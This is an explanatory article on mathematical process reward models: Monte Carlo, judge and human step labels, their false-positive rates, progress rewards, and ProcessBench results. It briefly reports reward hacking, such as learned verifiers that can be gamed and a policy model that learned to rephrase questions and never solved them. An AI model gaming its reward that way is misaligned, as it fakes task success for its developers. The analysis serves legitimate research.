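# Process Reward Models from Qwen and Skywork: What Was Learned About Step-Level Labels

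## Process reward models, step labels and the Qwen and Skywork releases

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Like other reward models, it rates another model's output so that developers can pick the best of several outputs or train that model to produce better ones. An outcome reward model (ORM) is simpler. It gives the whole solution one score and is trained only on whether the final answer is right. The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy model.

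Language models sometimes reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, and an ORM trained only on final answers learns to reward such solutions. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) adds that step labels are more informative on hard problems. Most solutions to these problems contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong gives the reward model little information, while a step label shows where the error is. The paper also argues that PRMs have a safety benefit because they reward reasoning that people have endorsed and not just a result.

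Training data for a process reward model (PRM) is hard to obtain. A computer can compare a final answer with an answer key, but no key exists for the steps in between, which differ from one solution to the next. In late 2024 and early 2025, two Chinese teams, Skywork at Kunlun and Qwen at Alibaba, released open PRMs for mathematics. The Qwen team then reported in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) that the source of the step labels strongly affects what a PRM learns.

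### A solution in steps

The model card that Qwen published with one of its PRMs contains a small worked example. On Friday some neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos in Sue's yard. On Saturday they take a third of them away, paint those white and put them back. On Sunday they add 18 more pink ones. How many more pink flamingos than white ones are there? The solution on the card runs, in shortened form:

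1. The yard starts with 18 pink flamingos.
2. The neighbours take away 6, which leaves 12, and return the 6 in white. The yard now has 12 + 6 = 18 pink flamingos and 6 white ones.
3. Another 18 pink flamingos make 36 pink and 6 white.
4. The difference is 36 − 6 = 30.

The mistake is in step 2, which counts the six repainted birds as both pink and white. The yard has 12 pink flamingos on Saturday and 30 on Sunday, and the right answer is 24. Qwen's PRM gives the four steps scores of 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ORM would return a single score for the whole text.

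Steps 3 and 4 are harder to classify because their arithmetic is correct but relies on a wrong count. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) regard correctness after the first error as ambiguous for this reason. Their Qwen paper, *PROCESSBENCH*, introduced an error-finding test in which the task is to identify only the earliest wrong step. Lightman and colleagues also labelled nothing beyond the first error, and Zhang and colleagues drop later steps from their training data.

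There is also no mathematical rule for where one step ends and the next begins. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their policy model to put each step on a new line. Qwen splits solutions at blank lines, but Zheng and colleagues found that policy models used blank lines inconsistently. Some put them between fragments of a step, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. For their test, Zheng and colleagues used a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to divide the solutions again into more even steps.

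### Where step labels come from

A step label is a training target that indicates whether, or how far, a step is correct. The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 with the paper by Lightman and colleagues. Labellers read solutions that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The labellers knew the correct final answer but were not given a reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. To join the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions.

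The training set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team selected these solutions from the policy model's output rather than sampling at random. For most of the project, it chose solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from its current PRM, because the PRM had certainly missed a mistake in each. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73% of the individual steps are correct.

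Labour on this scale is expensive. Math-Shepherd, a method and dataset that Peiyi Wang and colleagues published at the end of 2023, does without human readers. It produces Monte Carlo labels, so named because they rest on repeated random sampling. The procedure needs a problem with a known answer $a^*$ and a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$. To label step $s_i$, it cuts the solution off after that step and hands the beginning to a language model, the completer, which continues $K$ times to a final answer. If those answers are $a_1, \dots, a_K$, the soft label is the share that match the known one:

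$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The hard label discards the proportion and keeps only whether any continuation succeeded:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a completer continues eight times from a step in the flamingo problem and reaches the correct answer, 24, in three of them. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is 1. If none reaches 24, both labels are 0. Zhang and colleagues use eight continuations per step ($K = 8$), so a five-step solution can take up to forty continuations to label. This takes computing time but no human reading, and the open Math-Shepherd dataset reached roughly 440,000 samples.

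The soft label estimates the step's value, which is the probability that a given model, continuing from that step, reaches the right final answer. A step's value may not match its correctness, because the model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one.

The method remains in use, partly because it doesn't require anyone to understand the steps being labeled. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) applies both formulas to a model whose intermediate steps are six vectors of numbers rather than text a person could check.

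A judge label comes from a language model that checks the step directly. Zhang and colleagues print the instructions they gave their judge, again Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge receives the problem and the solution, divided into numbered paragraphs, and analyzes each paragraph, recalculating where necessary. At the first error, it describes the fault, skips the remaining paragraphs and concludes that the solution is incorrect. This method needs no answer key or continuations, but the judge's own mathematical ability limits how accurate the labels can be.

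Judge labels have since spread beyond mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses them for systems that search through documents before answering a question, with Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B as the judge. When the research team labelled 50 of the search-and-answer records by hand, its step labels agreed with the judge's 84% of the time. The audit is small and uses the team's own data, but it gives an idea of how often judge labels are wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to a newer alternative, in which step-level verifiers learn from formal verification tools, programs that check a derivation mechanically.

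### How Qwen builds a PRM

Zhang and colleagues build Qwen's PRMs from the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a series of language models that Qwen had already tuned for mathematics. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer, the language-modelling head, uses the model's internal state at each token to predict the next one. The team replaces this head with a scoring head made of two linear layers. They then train the model on solutions with step labels, comparing the new head's output with the label only at the last token of each step.

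Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step $t$ as

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ are the steps up to and including step $t$, $f_\theta$ is the model with its scoring head, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. Step 2 of the flamingo solution therefore gets its score without any influence from steps 3 and 4.

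Qwen's training loss depends on the kind of label. For a hard label $y_t$, a yes-or-no verdict, Qwen uses cross-entropy, $-y_t\log r_t-(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$, which grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. For a soft label, it uses the squared error, $(r_t-y_t)^2$, which pulls the score $r_t$ towards the observed proportion of successes.

To use the finished model, a developer inserts a special marker after every step, and the step's score is the probability of the "positive" class at that marker. A single pass through the solution gives all the scores. OpenAI's earlier PRM instead kept the language model's usual output and predicted the label as one more token. The survey also describes later designs, including generative PRMs, which write a critique of a step before scoring it, and implicit PRMs, which derive step scores without any step labels. All of these are learned predictors,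 and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* warns that a learned verifier can be gamed in a way that a programmed check cannot.

### From step scores to a chosen solution

Many uses of a PRM require one number per solution, so the developer has to combine the step scores. Four rules for doing this are common, and they give widely different scores for the flamingo solution.

| Rule | Score of the flamingo solution | Consequence |
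|---|---|---|
| Product of all steps | 0.15 | Every doubtful step lowers the score, and long solutions tend to score lower |
| Minimum | 0.23 | The weakest step decides |
| Average | 0.71 | Good steps can outweigh a bad one |
| Last step | 0.94 | Earlier scores drop out |

The same four step scores can place a wrong solution near the bottom of the scale or near the top, depending on how they are combined. Lightman and colleagues chose the product, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. The product is slightly biased against long solutions, because five steps scored at 0.95 each multiply to 0.77 and ten multiply to 0.60. The choice made little difference in their test, where the product reached 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues also use the product in their main comparisons, while Skywork averages the step scores.

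The percentages in Lightman and colleagues' test come from best-of-N, the usual way of testing a reward model. The policy model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the tester checks the final answer of the highest-scoring solution. The baseline is majority vote, which uses no reward model and takes the most common final answer among the N solutions. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of the N solutions has the right answer, so it is the upper limit for any method of selecting among them.

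If five of eight solutions to the flamingo problem end in 30 and three end in the correct answer, 24, majority vote returns 30 and fails, while pass@8 counts a success. Best-of-8 succeeds only if one of the three solutions ending in 24 gets the top score. That solution counts even if it reached 24 through a mistake, because only the final answer is graded.

In 2023, such tests provided evidence in favor of PRMs. OpenAI's PRM chose from 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems and picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, more often than both an ORM and majority vote. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%. The ORM and the PRM were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the form of supervision varied,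 and the PRM did better again.

### The releases

In November 2024, Skywork published the Skywork o1 Open series, named after OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It consists of a chat model and two PRMs, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The team tested the PRMs on mathematics and programming, using best-of-64 as the measure. Both PRMs are built on Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, so Skywork's 7B model and Qwen's later 7B model share a base model. However, Skywork's model card names the base models but does not explain how the steps were labelled, so a gap between the two models' results is not direct evidence for one kind of label over another.

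ProcessBench followed in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions in which mathematically trained experts marked the earliest error or found none, and it tests whether a model can do the same. Qwen trained a baseline PRM alongside it, using the human labels from PRM800K and counting neutral steps as positive. The flamingo scores come from this model.

Qwen opened the public repository of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 13 January 2025. The paper by Zhang and colleagues, from the same month, also presents a 72B version. The team trained both models on solutions for which Monte Carlo and judge labels agreed about the first error. That summer, the Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper by Zheng and colleagues in the main proceedings of its annual conference and the one by Zhang and colleagues in the companion volume, *Findings*. The two papers share many authors. Qwen supplied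 the base models for both families of PRM, wrote the error-finding test and evaluated its own models on it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels are worse at finding errors than PRMs trained on judge or human labels. They also conclude that best-of-N is a misleading test on its own, because it checks only final answers and so favours PRMs that tolerate flawed reasoning or in effect score the answer instead of the steps.

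## What a Monte Carlo label measures

A Monte Carlo label estimates how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a given step. This differs from whether the step is correct, so training on these labels might produce models that are poor at finding errors. For example, the claim that 481 is prime is false (it is 13 × 37), regardless of which model continues from it or how often that model reaches the right answer.

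Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, state the principle that correctness is intrinsic to the reasoning and should not vary with the model that continues it. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish a PRM, which judges the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success. By their definitions, training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels brings the principles of a value model into it.

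Wang and colleagues, who introduced these labels in Math-Shepherd, explicitly defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, because people reason in order to reach well-founded results. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program evaluates a position by playing on from it many times, and they accepted that it would add some noise. They also graded their labels against human judgements of 160 steps, which makes sense only if a step's potential to lead to the correct answer is a fair proxy for its correctness.

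Papers have continued to use the term "PRM" loosely. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some authors define a PRM as a predictor of eventual success and others as a judge of each step. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise criticizes the literature for blurring reward models and value models. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), goes further and says that correctness and value may be independent of each other. That seems too strong as a general claim, since a mistake usually lowers the chance of a right answer, but correctness and value can differ greatly.

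### False positives and false negatives

Let $q$ be the value of a step, meaning the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from there. If the $K$ continuations are independent, the number of successes $C$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(C=c)=\binom{K}{c}\,q^{c}(1-q)^{K-c}$$

The hard label is 0 only if every continuation fails, so

$$P(y^{\text{hard}}=1)=1-(1-q)^{K}$$

The correctness of the step appears nowhere in this formula. It matters only through its effect on $q$.

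The second step of the flamingo solution counts the six repainted birds as both pink and white. A completer might detect that 18 pink and 6 white birds are more than the yard holds, recount them and finish correctly. If it does so 30% of the time, then with eight continuations the wrong step has a probability of $1-0.7^8$, or about 94%, of getting the label 1, which is a false positive.

Suppose the completer reaches the right answer only 5% of the time from a correct opening step in an olympiad problem. All eight continuations fail with probability $0.95^8$, so the step gets the label 0, a false negative, about 66% of the time.

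| Completer's success rate from the step | If the step is wrong: chance of a false positive | If the step is right: chance of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 66% |
| 10% | 57% | 43% |
| 30% | 94% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A correct step and a wrong step in the same problem normally belong in different rows. If the completer succeeds half the time after correct steps and 1% of the time after wrong ones, the labels are good: 0.4% of correct steps are labeled wrong, and 8% of wrong steps are labeled correct. Hard labels work well where mistakes nearly always lead to a wrong answer and correct steps often lead to the right one.

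A stronger completer tends to raise the success rate after both right and wrong steps, which removes false negatives and adds false positives. A harder problem has the opposite effect. One dataset can therefore contain mostly false positives on school problems and mostly false negatives on competition problems. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on cleaning up such labels, attributes the noise mainly to the completer's limitations. But a better completer would only partly fix it, because a perfect one would recover from every mistake, and every step would get the label 1.

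Sampling more continuations reduces false negatives but increases false positives. If the completer succeeds 5% of the time from a correct step, using 64 continuations instead of eight lowers the false-negative rate from 66% to about 4%. But a wrong step from which the completer recovers 5% of the time then gets the label 1 in 96% of cases instead of 34%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they checked labels by hand. Hard labels became less accurate beyond four continuations, and they suspected false positives were the cause.

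Small labeling error rates per step also add up over a solution. Suppose a correct solution has six steps before its last one, each with a success rate of 30%. Each of these steps has a 94.2% chance of getting the label 1, so the chance that all six do is $0.942^6$, or about 70%. In the other 30% of cases, at least one correct step is labeled as an error.

False positives can come from continuations that recover from a mistake, and also from those that reach the right answer by invalid reasoning, since both count as successes.

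Xie and colleagues give two solutions that show how both errors might surface in a trained model. In one, a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gives only 40 out of 100 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. In the other, the problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101, and the PRM gives 89 to a step that wrongly treats 481 as prime. A completer could still reach the right answer from that step by testing whether 481 has smaller factors. Both cases are hand-picked and show a trained model's scores instead of the labels themselves, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't indicate how common it is.

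### Stricter thresholds and soft labels

An obvious way to reduce false positives is to require more than one success. The next table applies stricter rules to the wrong step with a 30% success rate, the right step with a 5% rate, and a right step with a 40% rate from a moderately hard problem.

| Successes required out of 8 | Wrong step at 30%: labelled right | Right step at 5%: labelled wrong | Right step at 40%: labelled wrong |
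|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 66% | 2% |
| 2 | 74% | 94% | 11% |
| 4 | 19% | over 99.9% | 59% |

Requiring four successes removes most of the false positives, but it also rejects more than half of the correct steps in the moderately hard problem. No threshold can accept the correct step at 5% and reject the incorrect step at 30%, because the incorrect step has the higher value. When Zhang and colleagues trained with different thresholds, the most lenient one, which requires a single success, worked best.

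Soft labels avoid the threshold by keeping the proportion of successes. The average soft label equals $q$, so it is an unbiased estimate of value. It is still a poor measure of correctness, because the wrong step averages 0.30 and the right one 0.05. Zhang and colleagues object that a step is either correct or not, and that training a model on many correct steps with labels below 1 makes it worse at telling right from wrong.

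Soft labels are also noisy at this sample size. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$, which is 0.18 for a step with a true value of 0.5 and eight continuations. Such a step would get a label of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, in about 29% of runs. Halving the noise takes four times as many continuations. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a model trained to match the observed proportion may fit this sampling noise. It proposes treating each label as a count of successes out of $K$ trials, which preserves information about the label's uncertainty.

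Neither label would measure correctness even with unlimited data. A model that minimises squared error on soft labels learns their average for each partial solution, which is $q$. A model that minimises cross-entropy on hard labels learns the probability that the label is 1. With eight continuations, this is $1-(1-q)^8$, the completer's pass@8 from that step, or the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. This probability increases with $q$, so hard labels rank steps in the same order as soft labels, though they spread out the low values. A PRM can rank steps differently only if it fits its labels imperfectly, for instance by learning the common signs of a mistake and ignoring the exceptions.

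### The case for measuring progress

All of this counts against Monte Carlo labels only if a process reward should measure correctness. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) that it should not. They want to help a policy model find correct final answers, either by searching among possible steps or through reinforcement learning, which trains the model on rewards for its own output. They argue that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, and that penalizing these steps could stop it from exploring.

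They are not satisfied with plain value either. Value mixes the quality of a step with the promise of the position before it. They propose to reward progress, the change in the chance of success that the step brings. With $q_\mu(t)$ for the chance that a model $\mu$ succeeds after step $t$, the progress made by that step is

$$A_\mu(t)=q_\mu(t)-q_\mu(t-1)$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage. The model $\mu$, which the team calls the prover, generates the continuations. It should differ from the policy model $\pi$ that the developer wants to improve.

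The difference matters in beam search, where the policy model extends several partial solutions at once and only the highest-scoring few are kept. Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and its next step lowers that to 55%, while another starts at 20% and its next step raises it to 40%. Ranking by value puts the first solution ahead, 0.55 to 0.40, even though its step did harm, whereas ranking by progress puts the second ahead, +0.20 to −0.05. Setlur and colleagues combine the two in the score $q_\pi(t)+\alpha A_\mu(t)$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. If the policy and prover had the same chances of success in this example, the helpful step would score higher once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.6.

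The choice of prover raises the same problem as the choice of completer. Progress is close to zero at every step if the prover is so strong that it succeeds from almost any step, or so weak that it almost never succeeds. The team shows this with provers that make $K$ attempts and keep the best, so that their chance of success is $1-(1-q)^K$, which is also the formula for the hard label. If a step raises the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 20%, progress is 0.10 for a prover with one attempt and 0.25 with four, but only 0.03 with 32, because that prover was already likely to succeed. In beam search with a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's open Gemma family, four attempts worked better than two or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the 9-billion-parameter version was a better prover than the model itself.

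Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers to predict progress and used them on problems from MATH. Beam search with these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM, and used compute 1.5 to 5 times more efficiently. In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over an ORM alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. When the reward used plain value from a strong prover, the policy model learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. These experiments are good evidence for preferring progress to value or outcome scores. They are weaker evidence for preferring it to correctness, since the main comparisons include no PRM trained on human step labels, and every result is based on final-answer accuracy.

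There is also a theoretical argument for progress. Added up over a solution of $n$ steps, the changes cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}A_\mu(t)=q_\mu(n)-q_\mu(0)$$

After the last step, $q_\mu(n)$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The starting chance $q_\mu(0)$ is the same for every solution to a given problem. The total progress therefore ranks complete solutions exactly as their final answers do, and a policy model cannot raise it by padding. Padding can raise total value, because a solution that stays in a promising position gets the high score again at every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this result: the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward that is optimal for the outcome, while value can lead to worse results. A good prover is still worth looking for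 because it affects how fast a model learns, although it doesn't change which solutions are best.

Measurements of progress are noisy because each is the difference between two noisy estimates. If a mistake lowers the chance of success from 50% to 30% and each figure comes from eight continuations, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.24, which is larger than the 0.20 drop. A verifier can average out some of this noise over many similar steps. Setlur and colleagues found that it was better to cover more partial solutions when the sampling budget was small, and to draw more continuations from each when it was larger.

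Zhang and colleagues concede in an appendix that value models are "particularly well-suited" to search, because they predict whether a step will lead to the right final answer, which even a correct step may not do. In their search experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed eight candidates for every step, and they kept the one that their PRM scored highest. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM, this averaged 66.6% over seven mathematics benchmarks, practically the same as the 66.5% from picking one of eight complete solutions with an ORM. They did not test a value model in this experiment, but they suggest combining its score with the PRM's. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) does so with a model that has two outputs, one for the correctness of the steps so far and one for the chance of eventual success.

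### A value function as an error-finder

If value and correctness usually move together, a good value function might still find errors. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, offers a test. The paper starts from the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, which learn from pairs of complete responses and produce a meaningful score only at the last token. Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, wants the score at every earlier token to equal the expected final score:

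$$r(x,y_{0:k})=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{0:k}\big]$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y$ the full response and $y_{0:k}$ its beginning up to token $k$. Two additional training terms push the model towards this condition. One penalises the squared distance between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other penalises the squared distance between neighbouring scores. They match the two standard ways of training a value function in reinforcement learning. In later checks, the model met the condition only approximately.

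Nikulkov then used ProcessBench, Qwen's error-finding test, to evaluate a version trained on mathematics. The training solutions were divided into steps, but only the final answers were labelled. To find mistakes, Nikulkov looked for large drops in the score from one step to the next, and tuned the cut-off on ProcessBench's easiest problems. In one example, the score stays level for two correct steps, then drops sharply when the solution derives $y=2$ from $2y=2$. The method is close to Setlur and colleagues' idea of progress, applied to finding errors.

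Nikulkov's model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, reached an average F1 of 44.9. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model both locates errors and accepts correct solutions. The best implicit PRM on the same base scored 43.2. Two Llama-based PRMs trained on Monte Carlo step labels scored 28.4 and 26.6, which suggests that outcome data can train a model to locate errors at least as well as those labels did. However, the models also differ in their data, training and rule for finding errors. Qwen's released PRMs scored much higher, at 73.5 for the 7B model and 78.3 for the 72B, but they start from models already tuned for mathematics. A version of Nikulkov's model trained on general preference data scored only 23.7.

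Nikulkov also agrees with Zhang and colleagues that the intermediate score captures the expected outcome after continuation, "not intrinsic prefix quality", and that it depends on the model that writes the rest.

### What the score is for

Four invented steps show where the measures agree and where they part.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success before and after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
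| Makes a slip that the prover sometimes repairs | No | 0.50, 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Opens a very hard problem correctly | Yes | 0.02, 0.05 | +0.03 |
| Reaches a true and useful result by an invalid argument | No | 0.10, 0.60 | +0.50 |

Progress is a better label than value for the slip and the hard opening, because it has the right sign in both cases. The right label for the invalid argument depends on what the PRM is for. For a developer who wants a policy model to reach more right answers, the argument is the most useful step in the table, and Setlur and colleagues' reward would reinforce it. But for someone who has to rely on the reasoning, such as a teacher marking a proof or a developer who wants to reward only reasoning that people would endorse, it is the most important step for the PRM to catch.

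## ProcessBench and its human-marked errors

Qwen's ProcessBench measures how well a model can find the first error in a solution's reasoning. It compares the model's answer with that of human experts.

### The task

The model receives a problem and a solution divided into steps $s_0, \dots, s_{n-1}$. It must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Indices start at 0, so 2 refers to the third step.

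An example from Zheng and colleagues asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote the solution, which runs in shortened form:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: Since 568 − 360 = 208, cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
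- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The experts' label is 2. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, which means cos θ = cos(360° − θ). Subtracting from 180° instead reverses the sign, since cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos(−28°) is about +0.88. The correct identity gives cos 208° = cos 152°, so $n$ is 152. Step 3 is true on its own but continues from a false equation. A model that answers 1 or 3 gets no credit.

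To test a PRM, the tester has it score every step, sets a cut-off, and reports the first step that scores below it. The tester can also run a general language model on the same test as a critic, by prompting it to check the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the index of the first one with an error. On the cosine problem, Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers, checked the identity in step 2 with an angle of 30°. It found that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30° and correctly answered 2.

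Zheng and colleagues list four broad kinds of error: wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid. The experts could also use their own judgement, and did not record which kind of error they found.

### How Qwen built the test

ProcessBench's problems come from the test sets of four public collections. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, while MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain competition problems, many at olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen family and Meta's Llama family generated the solutions. For OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the team left out the less accurate models.

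Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divided the solutions again into more even steps. It altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team removed any solution whose final answer had changed. The model also compared the final answers with the reference answers. The finished test has 3,400 solutions, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 from each of the other three collections. Half of the solutions from each collection have right final answers and half have wrong ones.

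The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination, but they hesitated over problems they did not know how to solve, which made their work slower and less reliable. The team therefore gave them reference solutions and told them to still check the model's solution step by step. Unlike PRM800K, ProcessBench accepts the risk that annotators favour the reference method to get more confident labels.

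Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. The team left out solutions on which no three of the five agreed, and about 30% of all solutions were discarded during annotation. The team also dropped the cases, under 1%, in which the final answer was wrong but the experts found no error.

The agreement figures give an idea of how hard the labeling was. The first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions in the finished test, but on only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with an error. For 26.6% of these Omni-MATH solutions, only three of five experts agreed on the label. The other two may have found a different first error or no error at all.

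Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems, and that dropping disputed solutions may bias the selection. A stricter rule for agreement would have produced fewer wrong labels but removed more of the difficult cases that the test is meant to cover. A moderate number of wrong labels matters little for comparing models if it affects them all equally. It matters more near the top of the scale, where a model may lose points for disagreeing with a wrong label.

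### Right answers from flawed solutions

The annotators also found that many solutions with the right final answer contained an error, and the share rose steeply as the problems got harder.

| Collection | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error | Right-answer solutions that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
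| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |

The last column can be calculated from the others, because the team dropped any error-free solution with a wrong answer. Omni-MATH has 500 solutions with right answers, and 241 of them are free of errors, so the other 259 contain errors.

This finding strengthens the case against Monte Carlo labeling, which counts a flawed continuation as a success if its final answer is right. Such cases are rare on GSM8K, but if continuations on Omni-MATH resemble the solutions in the test, about half of the successes there contain a mistake. Zheng and colleagues argue that this could invalidate many of the labels on hard problems.

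However, the percentages describe a constructed sample, not the output of any one model. The team chose the solutions so that half have right answers, so 51.8% is a share of the solutions with right answers and doesn't measure how often the models reached one. The team also balanced the sample to avoid too many solutions from the weakest or strongest models, and the share might be different if each model had contributed in proportion to its right answers. The rise with difficulty is better supported, since it appeared for every model that wrote solutions, and no model had a notably higher error rate than the rest.

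Some details of the method could also affect the figures. The 30% of solutions that were discarded may have contained more or fewer errors than the rest. If Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked a wrong final answer as correct, the solution would appear in the last column. The experts' definition of an error includes missing justifications, which may not affect the answer. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the shares can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

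In *Reasoning Jury*, a study from Amazon, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Nvidia's model nemotron-3-super solve the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, 64 times each. A panel of other language models then looked for defects in the reasoning. Of the 1,536 attempts with the right answer, 505 (33%) had at least one defect that the panel considered more than neutral. On average, the panel found 0.17 fatal defects per attempt with a right answer and 2.31 per attempt with a wrong one. No person checked these verdicts, and the attempts are long working notes in which a model may later correct itself, so the 33% should not be compared directly with ProcessBench's figures. The results still suggest that models newer than those of 2024 sometimes reach right answers through flawed reasoning.

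### The score

ProcessBench combines two accuracies. Let $a_{\text{err}}$ be the share of flawed solutions for which a model names exactly the right step, and $a_{\text{cor}}$ the share of error-free solutions for which it returns −1. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}}+a_{\text{cor}}}$$

Qwen's baseline PRM, the one trained on OpenAI's PRM800K, located 226 of the 759 errors in Omni-MATH, or 29.8%. It accepted 208 of the 241 error-free solutions, or 86.3%. Its score is therefore

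$$F_1=\frac{2\times 29.8\times 86.3}{29.8+86.3}=44.3$$

The ordinary average of the two accuracies is 58.1, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower accuracy. A model that always answers −1 would have an ordinary average of 50 and an F1 of 0. This F1 differs from the usual one in machine learning, which combines precision and recall, so some later papers call it balanced F1.

A model's overall score is the plain average of its four F1 scores. GSM8K therefore counts as much as Omni-MATH, although it has fewer than half as many solutions and is much easier.

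### The first results

Zheng and colleagues tested five PRMs from other teams, their own baseline and a range of prompted critics. The table shows some of the scores from December 2024.

| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork 1.5B | PRM | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 36.4 |
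| Skywork 7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen's PRM800K baseline, 7B | PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Skywork's 7B model beat Qwen's baseline on GSM8K but got less than half the baseline's score on the two olympiad collections. On OlympiadBench, it located only 17.9% of the errors and also rejected most of the error-free solutions, accepting just 31.9%. Math-Shepherd accepted 71.1% of the error-free solutions but located only 15.0% of the errors.

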